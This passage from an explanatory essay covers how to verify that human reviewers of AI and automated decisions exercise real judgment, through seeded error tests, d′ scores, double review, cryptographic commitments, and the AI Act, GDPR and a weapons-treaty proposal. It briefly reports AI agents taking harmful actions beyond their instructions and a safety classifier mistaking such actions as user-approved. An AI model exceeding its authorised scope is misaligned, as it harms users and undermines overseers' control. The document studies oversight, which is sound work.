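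The 13.6% also may not apply to the controller. Testers working on somebody else's code in a test environment have little to lose, and might be more careful with their own money or files. But they knew they were being evaluated, which often makes people more careful. All of them reviewed programming commands, and a financial controller may find a wrong account number easier or harder to notice than a dangerous line of code. The study is strong evidence that most people in this setting approved a dangerous request, but it doesn't establish an error rate for payment approvals.

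Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and flagged sessions are not typical. The difference is consistent with the experiment but is much weaker evidence about what caused the harm.

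### Where human review helped

Cigna used PxDx to deny a claim from Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, for a $350 vitamin D test he had in 2021. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. The test itself had revealed the deficiency. He then asked for an outside review. An independent doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

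ProPublica chose this case because it went wrong, so it doesn't show how many other denials were mistaken. It does show what an individual review could add, since the outside doctor used facts about the patient that a comparison of codes leaves out. The second Cigna doctor also cited the patient's records but still reached the wrong answer, so consulting the records did not prevent the error. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so a small number of successful appeals is poor evidence that the original decisions were right.

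People may also have an advantage over software when an action's acceptability depends on what they meant. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. An employee had refused permission for some of these actions, and others were discovered afterwards. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. It had found what Anthropic calls "approval-shaped evidence" but did not check whether the approval covered the action. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change would know that the request did not include permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

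The 52 cases can't show whether people catch more than the classifier, because they include only actions that someone noticed. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment gives no direct evidence about how well people do this, because the testers had no live systems to protect.

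## Testing whether reviewers exercise judgment

A company can test how well the controller usually reviews requests by mixing in some that contain known errors and counting how many the controller refuses. The count can't show whether the controller examined the $2.4 million transfer, because a controller who examines 85% of requests perfectly and approves the rest without examining them will catch about as many errors as one who examines every request but misses 15% of the errors.

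### Seeded tests

Many airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the inserted images also give screeners more threats to find, which helps because people tend to miss targets they rarely see. At many airports under EU rules, a screener whose score falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

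Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the inserted threats. But when 51 of them rated a sample of 600 images, 34% of the images were rated unrealistic. Some showed a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Threats in such images should be easier to spot, so the screeners would probably catch less than 88% of real weapons. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on them also do well in a certification test.

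US clinical laboratories must similarly process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, as Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*.

To test the controller, the company could have the agent request a payment to a real supplier with the wrong account number. The payment system would need a secret list of these tests. Otherwise, if the controller approved one, the signature would be valid and the money would go out.

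The planted error should come from the agent, as a real one would, because people may treat machines' mistakes differently from human ones. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, and labelled the score as coming from either a human or an AI. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* appears to describe the same experiment. It reports that more than 1,300 teachers took part, and that they were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score if they believed an AI had given it.

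Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sends undercover testers through airport checkpoints with simulated bombs and other threat items. *Aviation Security* (2019), a federal audit by the Government Accountability Office, compared tests run by local airport staff with the same tests run by headquarters staff. Screeners caught more of the local testers' items, and the gap was wider than the TSA accepts. One screener said that officers often knew about a local test because the testers used the same bag every time.

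The company should therefore use testers from outside the treasury department and have them vary the errors. According to an archived TSA page, *Covert Testing*, testers start again with harder tests once officers consistently discover the old ones.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose the controller receives 1,000 requests in a month, and testers have planted errors in 20 of them. The results are:

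| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded bad requests | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Good requests | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Signal detection theory describes how well someone distinguishes cases that contain a target from cases that don't. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* applies it to airport screeners, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) to people who monitor AI systems. The hit rate is the share of bad requests that the controller refuses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good requests that the controller refuses:

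hit rate = 17 / 20 = 85%

false-alarm rate = 49 / 980 = 5%

A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a controller who refused everything would have a hit rate of 100%. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two. The theory assumes that each request arouses some level of suspicion and that the controller refuses when suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion of good requests follows one bell curve, and suspicion of bad requests follows another of the same width, further to the right. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is d′:

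d′ = z(0.85) − z(0.05) = 1.04 − (−1.64) ≈ 2.7

z(0.85) is 1.04 because 85% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.04 standard deviations above its mean. A stricter controller refuses more of everything, so both rates rise, but d′ stays the same under these assumptions.

A reviewer who refuses 5% of requests at random will, on average, refuse one of the 20 bad requests and 49 of the 980 good ones. Both rates are 5%, so d′ is 0. This reviewer approves 95% of requests, close to the controller's 93.4%, but only the controller's approvals are evidence that a request is good. Of the controller's 934 approved requests, 3 are bad (0.3%), compared with 19 of the random reviewer's 950 (2%, the same share as before the review).

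Twenty tests are too few to estimate the hit rate precisely. With 17 hits in 20 tests, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true hit rates reasonably compatible with that result) runs from about 64% to 95%. With 170 hits in 200 tests, it would run from about 79% to 89%.

The false-alarm rate is also accurate only if all 980 other requests were good. Some of the 49 that the controller refused may have contained real errors, which would make those refusals correct, so somebody has to investigate all 49. A high d′ also doesn't show that a person found the errors, because a program that compares account numbers could score just as well on these tests.

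### Tests of people who review AI's work

In Anthropic's seeded test, only 13.6% of the professional testers refused a dangerous command. People also missed many errors in other recent experiments. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who checked an agent's work using a detailed list of its steps missed small but consequential mistakes.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people write Python functions with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a flaw that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants missed the flaw in 43 of 71 such tasks, although the instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore learns little by asking its controllers whether they are sure of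 their approvals.

The share of participants who fixed the flaw ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A tester can make the same reviewer look excellent or careless by choosing easier or harder errors, so an auditor who receives a hit rate should ask to see the test cases. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden flaws when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that finding a mistake makes people careful only briefly. If testers plant errors close together, they may measure this brief alertness.

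Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, want AI companies to report how often people override deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents. The measure would cover decisions companies reserve for humans, such as whether to release a model. Apollo has already planted failures to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that nobody had run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

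### Independent double review

A company can also learn about the controller without planting errors. A second person reviews a random sample of the same requests without seeing the controller's decisions. The share of decisions on which they agree is a poor measure of care, because two people who approve everything always agree. Even two who each refuse 5% at random agree about 90% of the time:

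0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

Shared refusals are more informative. If the controller refuses 50 requests and the second reviewer refuses 5% of all requests at random, they will share two or three refusals by chance. If they share 30, something about those requests probably led both to refuse, though it may have been something superficial, such as an unfamiliar supplier's name.

Double review can also stop errors, though probably fewer than simple multiplication suggests. If each reviewer misses 15% of errors and their mistakes are independent, both miss 2.25%. But suppose half of the errors are easy and nobody misses them, while each reviewer misses 30% of the hard ones. Each still misses 15% overall, but both now miss twice as many:

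0.5 × 0.30² = 4.5%

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI in software security, cites Knight and Leveson's finding that human teams make correlated mistakes even when they work independently. Two controllers with the same training may both overlook a well-made fake invoice.

### Recording a view before the recommendation

Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. The company can separate the controller's own view from the AI's by having the controller record an answer before the recommendation appears.

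Suppose the AI wrongly recommends approval for all 20 seeded requests. The controller refuses 17 of them before seeing the recommendations, but only 12 afterward. The auditor now knows that the controller can find most of these errors unaided and that the AI's recommendations led the controller to reverse five correct refusals. The final decisions alone would have shown only that the controller caught 60% of the errors.

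The evidence that this method makes people more careful is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier research in which interventions that interrupt automatic acceptance, including requiring people to commit to a judgment first, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations of the AI's advice did. But three such interventions failed in a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective interventions frustrating or cumbersome. A frustrated controller might enter "approve" as the first answer every time and then wait for the AI. The seeded tests would reveal this, because the hit rate of the first answers would be zero.

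### Reasons, time and the effect of a refusal

A colleague can compare a random sample of the controller's written reasons with invoices, contracts and phone records. False or interchangeable reasons would suggest that the controller isn't exercising judgment, though accurate ones might still be someone else's work.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) found that people corrected fewer AI errors when flagging a mistake also required them to type in the right value. To reduce this effect, a company can ask for reasons in a random sample of both approvals and refusals, after the controller has decided, so that refusing takes no more work than approving. Counting refusals or corrections can't replace this check. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight and recommends reviewing individual cases too.

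In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden flaw and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the flaw. They also spent 62% of their time not typing when they caught the flaw, compared with 43% when they missed it, so a company that counted keystrokes as a sign of diligence might penalise people for stopping to think. Time per case is most useful for exposing an impossible pace, such as that of the Cigna director who denied 121,000 claims in two months.

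To test whether refusals change outcomes, the company can have the controller refuse a small payment between two of its own accounts, then check whether the money can still leave by another route, such as through a different approver. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends an audit that observes whether a rejection blocks every path and whether a modified action needs fresh approval, and its author's own approval queue failed that audit.

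Such a test shows clearly how the software behaved that day, but not whether the finance director will overrule the controller next month. The auditor should therefore also compare real refusals with the bank's list of later payments. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) likewise recommends analysing past cases to see whether reviewers could actually change outcomes.

### Commit and reveal

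Suppose the company announces that its controllers caught 95% of planted errors. It may have chosen the test cases after seeing the answers, or run several tests and published only the best result. Cryptographic commitments can rule out some of these tricks. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. As *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains, it must be hiding, so nobody can learn the message from it, and binding, so its author can't later open it to show a different message.

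The company can seal both the test cases and the controller's first answers:

1. Before the month begins, the testers write down the 20 seeded requests, the correct answers and the scoring rules. They add a long random number, called a salt, hash everything together and send the digest to an outside witness.
2. When a request arrives, the AI system makes its recommendation, "approve", and sends the witness a salted digest of it.
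3. The controller studies the request without seeing the recommendation and enters "refuse". The phone signs a salted digest of this answer and sends it to the witness.
4. The phone displays the recommendation, and the controller signs a final decision.
5. At the end of the month, the testers, the AI system and the phone send the auditor the original texts and salts. The auditor recomputes every digest and calculates the rates.

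In step 3, the phone computes:

SHA-256(request digest ‖ "refuse" ‖ salt)

Without the salt, anyone who had the request could hash it with "approve" and with "refuse" and see which digest matched. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar procedure to stop people who score AI models from copying each other's scores. In the company's version, the AI system can't change its recommendation to suit the controller's answer, and the controller can't rewrite the first answer after seeing the recommendation.

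The digests don't show that the phone hid the recommendation until step 4, or that nobody leaked the list of seeded requests to the controller. They also don't show whether the controller consulted another AI on a personal laptop before step 3, which may have happened. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI reviewer that could look up nine figures caught every planted error in short financial briefs. A controller who copied such a tool's answers might do better than 17 out of 20, and every digest would match. The company could watch the controller work for an afternoon or ask in person for an explanation of a recent decision, but neither would show what the controller did during the rest of the month.

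### Selective reporting

If the company dismisses the three missed tests as unfair, the controller's hit rate rises from 85% to 100%. The sealed scoring rules make such an exclusion visible. For the same reason, according to GAO, one TSA testing office must decide before testing begins which results to exclude. Its reports must also include a confidence interval for each detection rate.

A sealed test doesn't prevent repeated attempts. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), which proposes sealed exams for AI models, points out that teams can try many versions of a model in private and submit only the best. Similarly, the company could commit to five tests and reveal only one. The auditor and the company should therefore agree in advance how many tests there will be and what identifies each one.

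Letting the company choose which real approvals a second person will review also creates a selection problem. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, propose that the company first commit to its full list of approvals. A few seconds later, random numbers from a public source that neither the company nor the auditor controls determine the sample.

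A sample covering 10% of the list has a more than 99% chance of including at least one bad approval if there are 50, but only a 10% chance if there is one. The company could undermine the method by secretly redrawing the sample. With 1,000 approvals, ten of them bad, a single draw has a 35% chance of containing no bad ones. If the company can make five draws and show only the best, its chance of having a sample with no bad approvals rises to 88%. Karamuk and colleagues therefore allow only one commitment under each agreed name, and the auditor checks with independent servers which one they registered.

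None of this shows that the list is complete. Results can also go missing without dishonesty. An earlier *Aviation Security* report, published by GAO in 2016, found that airports submitted incomplete threat image projection results every year from 2009 to 2014 because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploads.

### What testing costs and where it fails

Controllers who are rewarded for a high score have a reason to pursue the score instead of good decisions. If only the hit rate counts, they can score well by refusing anything unusual, which delays legitimate payments. Including the false-alarm rate discourages this, but controllers may still concentrate on the kinds of error that testers usually plant. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends keeping test cases secret and replacing them regularly, which makes the cases harder to learn but also makes scores from different months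 harder to compare.

Testing also takes reviewers' time. At three minutes each, 1,000 requests take 50 hours, including one hour for the seeded requests. Having a colleague review 10% of the requests again adds five hours.

Monitoring can also invade reviewers' privacy, especially if the company tracks their eyes or heart rate. Dissanayake and colleagues collected both kinds of data, and neither reliably showed whether a participant had caught the hidden flaw. Seeded tests don't need such data, but employees may still resent a manager who tries to trick them. A company can tell employees that it runs tests without saying when, use individual results only for training, and publish results for the team as a whole. The auditor then learns less about the controller who approved the $2.4 million transfer.

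Rare, serious frauds are the hardest to test. Suppose the testers can create only five convincing large frauds a year, and the controller catches all of them. A controller who catches just 55% of such frauds would still have a 5% chance of this perfect score:

0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05

The testers' invoices may be less convincing than those of a criminal who has taken over the supplier's email account. Basing test cases on real frauds can help. Combining the results of several controllers gives a more precise estimate for the team. For the largest payments, the company can also require a call to a known number at the supplier, which protects it even if the controller notices nothing wrong with the invoice.

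Frequent tests raise the catch rate they measure, because people find targets more easily when they encounter them often. A controller who sees 20 planted errors a month may catch 85% of them but miss a larger share of real errors after the tests stop. The company should therefore continue the tests for as long as it relies on that rate.

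## What laws require: records, reviewers or real decisions

Laws on human involvement mostly concern decisions about people, not payments to suppliers. Suppose a lender's software scores loan applications and recommends refusing every applicant who scores too low, and an employee signs each refusal with an attested key. If a rejected applicant complains, the lender can produce a valid signature on that exact refusal. Whether that signature satisfies the law depends on the rule. Some rules require a record or a signature, some require a competent person who can intervene, and others depend on whether that person actually influenced the result.

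### Rules about records and signatures

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Under Article 12, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The log must help detect risks and monitor the system. For most systems, the article does not require the log to name the person who approved a result, and it does not mention signatures or hash chains. Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

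An ordinary log could therefore satisfy Article 12. A signed, tamper-evident one would give an auditor better evidence that nobody has altered the recorded refusals, but it could not show that the log contains every refusal.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep them with the records that financial services law requires. In other industries, an auditor who asks for a log after eight months may find that the company has lawfully deleted it.

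Technical standards may eventually add detail. According to Zhao and colleagues, ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had been at the final-draft stage since 28 August 2026. A European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was still awaiting approval in late September.

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing late standards as one reason. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that introduces scoring software in 2026 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to meet these duties.

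The EU's eIDAS regulation (No 910/2014) gives a qualified electronic signature "the equivalent legal effect of a handwritten signature". A qualified signature requires a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider. Courts may not reject other electronic signatures merely because they are electronic or unqualified, but the regulation does not automatically make them equivalent to handwritten ones.

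A qualified timestamp also creates a presumption that its date is accurate and that the data attached to it has not changed. Racioppi plans to use such timestamps to protect logs of AI agents' actions. They would make the logs harder to dispute in court, but they would not show whether the entries are true. Racioppi concedes that an operator could suppress entries before the next timestamp.

A qualified signature on a refusal would be strong evidence that the employee signed it. Like a handwritten signature, it would not show that the employee had read the application.

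**US drug and device rules.** The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates electronic records and signatures under Title 21, Part 11 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". A signed log can contain all of these, but it can't show, for example, that someone who signed for "review" actually reviewed the record.

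Stating the meaning of a signature is still useful. An employee who only touched a sensor could later claim that the touch confirmed receipt of a file. If the employee instead signed under the word "review" without opening the file, they have made a false statement in their own name, much as Jeffrey Stephan did in his foreclosure affidavits. Part 11 also allows only the genuine owner of an electronic signature to use it. An assistant who used the finance director's security key would break this rule, but the signature would still pass verification.

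### Rules about reviewers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's results too readily.

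This wording requires developers to make awareness possible, which is easier than preventing the bias. A developer might display the warning "This score may be wrong" above every application. A log could show that the warning appeared 1,200 times, but an employee who knew about automation bias could still follow the score every time. Zhao and colleagues note that a log of confirmations is not evidence that reviewers understand the system's limits or know about the bias.

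Article 26 separately requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Signatures can identify the reviewers, and signed certificates can show that they took a course. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often assume an organisational chart is enough. It recommends evidence that names the reviewer and sets out what they may decide, when they must intervene and to whom they escalate problems. It also recommends a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. That record is probably the most informative, because it can show a reviewer using authority that the other documents only describe.

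*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective, and adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements. An inspector can quickly check that a stop button works. To find out whether employees would recognise when to press it, the inspector needs something like a test with planted errors, which Article 14 does not explicitly require.

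The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive the second check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum cases where it would be disproportionate. Article 12 requires the logs of these systems to record who verified the results, the period of use, the reference database and the input that produced the match.

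A signed log can show that two different keys were used to confirm the match. It is weaker evidence that two people checked it separately, because the second person may have copied the first's answer. Having both commit to sealed answers would help, though they could still have discussed the match beforehand.

### Rules about the decision itself

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

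Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, companies have a reason to add a person to the process. Under guidance from European data protection regulators, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies automated results without any actual influence on them. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data.

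These criteria closely resemble the conditions for judgment. A signed log can show who approved a refusal and how often employees departed from the software's recommendation, but not that they considered the data or that a departure would have been allowed to stand. Under the guidance, companies should also record in their data protection impact assessment how much humans are involved and at what stage. An auditor can compare that description with how employees actually work.

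The GDPR also requires companies to be able to show that they follow its basic principles, including lawfulness. Zhao and colleagues left open how regulators should treat missing records of approvals. Under the GDPR, a lender that can't show what its reviewers did will have trouble showing that it complied, even if nobody can prove that the reviewers did nothing.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It maintained that its customers made the actual decisions.

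The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could lose their right to an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have to provide one and the bank generally wouldn't have the information.

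Article 22 may therefore still apply to an outside agency's score even if a bank employee signs the decision. A log of scores and outcomes could help show how strongly the bank relies on the score. But the CJEU did not decide how much review by bank staff would be enough for Article 22 not to apply to the score.

Article 22 may change. A proposal to simplify EU digital law also concerns automated decisions, and the EDPB, the EU's board of data protection regulators, issued a joint opinion on it in February 2026.

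The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the UK's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

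The Act also gives companies more freedom to make significant decisions without a person, while keeping tighter limits on the use of sensitive data such as health records. Companies must still tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A UK lender therefore has less reason to have people sign decisions reflexively, since it can often automate them openly with these safeguards. If the lender claims that people are meaningfully involved, a signed log has the same limits as in the EU.

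### A lender that signs every refusal

Suppose that in one month an EU lender's own software recommends 1,206 refusals. Two employees overturn 6 and sign the other 1,200, spending an average of nine seconds on each:

1,200 × 9 seconds = 10,800 seconds = 3 hours

Every signature verifies. A separate system stores the applicants' payslips and bank statements, and its complete access log shows that the employees opened them for the 6 applications they overturned and 40 of those they refused. They therefore signed the other 1,160 refusals, 97% of all refusals, without opening these documents.

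If the approval screen showed only the score, the employees did not consider all the relevant data for those 1,160 applicants, and a regulator could reasonably treat those refusals as solely automated. If it also summarised each applicant's income and debts, nine seconds might have been enough for an obvious case. For the other 40, the access log is consistent with a real review but doesn't prove that one took place.

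The 6 overturned recommendations suggest that the employees had some authority. The auditor can check this by finding out whether those applicants got their loans.

| Requirement | What the signed log can show | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a log (AI Act) | The recorded refusals are unaltered | Copies of all refusal letters, to find refusals missing from the log |
| Use competent reviewers with authority (AI Act) | Which employee's key signed each refusal | Training records and the outcomes of overturned refusals |
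| Enable awareness of automation bias (AI Act) | The software recorded displaying a warning | Interviews and seeded tests |
| Avoid a solely automated decision, unless an exception applies (GDPR) | Someone used an employee's key to sign each refusal | Access to applicants' files, the content of the approval screen and evidence of real influence |

The AI Act's requirements would matter only from December 2027, and only if the software falls within their scope. The GDPR already applies.

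The lender has two better options than collecting signatures. It can give employees the time, information and power to review each refusal properly, or it can accept that the refusals are automated and rely on one of the GDPR's exceptions. To use the contract exception, it would have to let rejected applicants obtain human intervention and show that automation is necessary, a requirement regulators interpret strictly. If 60 applicants asked for intervention and an employee spent half an hour on each case, the work would take 30 hours, ten times as long as the two employees spent signing all 1,200 refusals. This would probably involve more human judgment, even though a person would see far fewer cases.

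If the lender buys its scores from an agency instead, the score may itself be an automated decision by the agency under the SCHUFA ruling, and the agency would need its own legal basis for it. Better review by the lender might show that it doesn't draw strongly on the score, but more signatures alone would not.

### Sealed records for a weapons treaty

A data protection regulator can demand documents from the lender. An international body investigating an attack by a foreign army has less power, and the army has strong reasons to keep its methods secret and perhaps to lie. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a way to verify human control under these conditions in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

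Their treaty would ban weapons that select and attack targets autonomously, with narrow exceptions for defence against threats too fast for human reactions. Remote-controlled weapons would remain legal. Converting one to full autonomy might take only a software switch, and Gubrud and Altmann considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no such option. They therefore proposed checking suspicious attacks afterwards:

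1. The operator and the responsible commander each have a physical key containing an identity code. The weapon does not work without these keys.
2. The control console records what the operator sees, the commands it receives, and video of the operator's hands and view of the console.
3. When the operator orders an attack, a "glass box" on the console hashes the recording from just before and during the order. It stores the digest with the time. Unlike a black box, its hardware and software are public.
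4. A second glass box on the weapon records when it fires and a digest of the weapon's own data. It also stores the digest sent by the console.
5. Inspectors regularly collect the digests and check that the boxes work. The state keeps the recordings.
6. If there is evidence of an illegal autonomous attack, the treaty body asks the state for the recording and compares its digest with the one on file.

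If the digests match, the recording has not changed since the attack. The times can show that the order came before the shot, and the digest stored on the weapon shows that the weapon was in contact with that console. The treaty body learns nothing useful about tactics from the digests alone, so a state can keep its secrets until it needs to answer an accusation. It can then reveal selected details of one attack without letting inspectors examine its weapons software.

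But the state produces the recording. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave an order, and aim only for a trail that is hard to forge. If a state feeds the console staged video, the glass box will hash it like any other recording. Publishing the box's design doesn't prevent this, because a box that works as designed can still receive false data.

A state might also use a secret weapon with no glass box. The proposal requires states to register every remotely operated weapon, and a registered weapon that fired without a matching order would arouse suspicion. The treaty body would need evidence from outside the system to find unregistered weapons. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that inspections and national intelligence, combined with technical safeguards, would make violations too risky to be worth it. Whether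 the risk deters a state depends on how much military advantage it expects from cheating, and they accept that weapons of strategic importance may need stronger measures.

A state could also refuse to release a recording or claim that it was lost. The treaty body could still show that the console had registered an order at a certain time, but it couldn't recover the recording from the digest. The treaty would need to specify consequences for failing to produce a recording, because otherwise a state would be better off losing an incriminating one than releasing it.

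Even an authentic recording may not show who or what chose the target. Gubrud and Altmann criticised a 2012 US Defense Department directive for not making clear what it means for an operator to "select" a target. They asked whether the operator could just say "Go" if the machine presented only one. They wanted commanders to have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire if they did not. They also hoped that technical safeguards could verify that decisions were based on "human, not machine judgment".

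The recording could reveal some violations of that standard, for instance if the commander had only a machine-generated label on the screen and no other information. It could not confirm that an operator who saw a clear image had assessed it.
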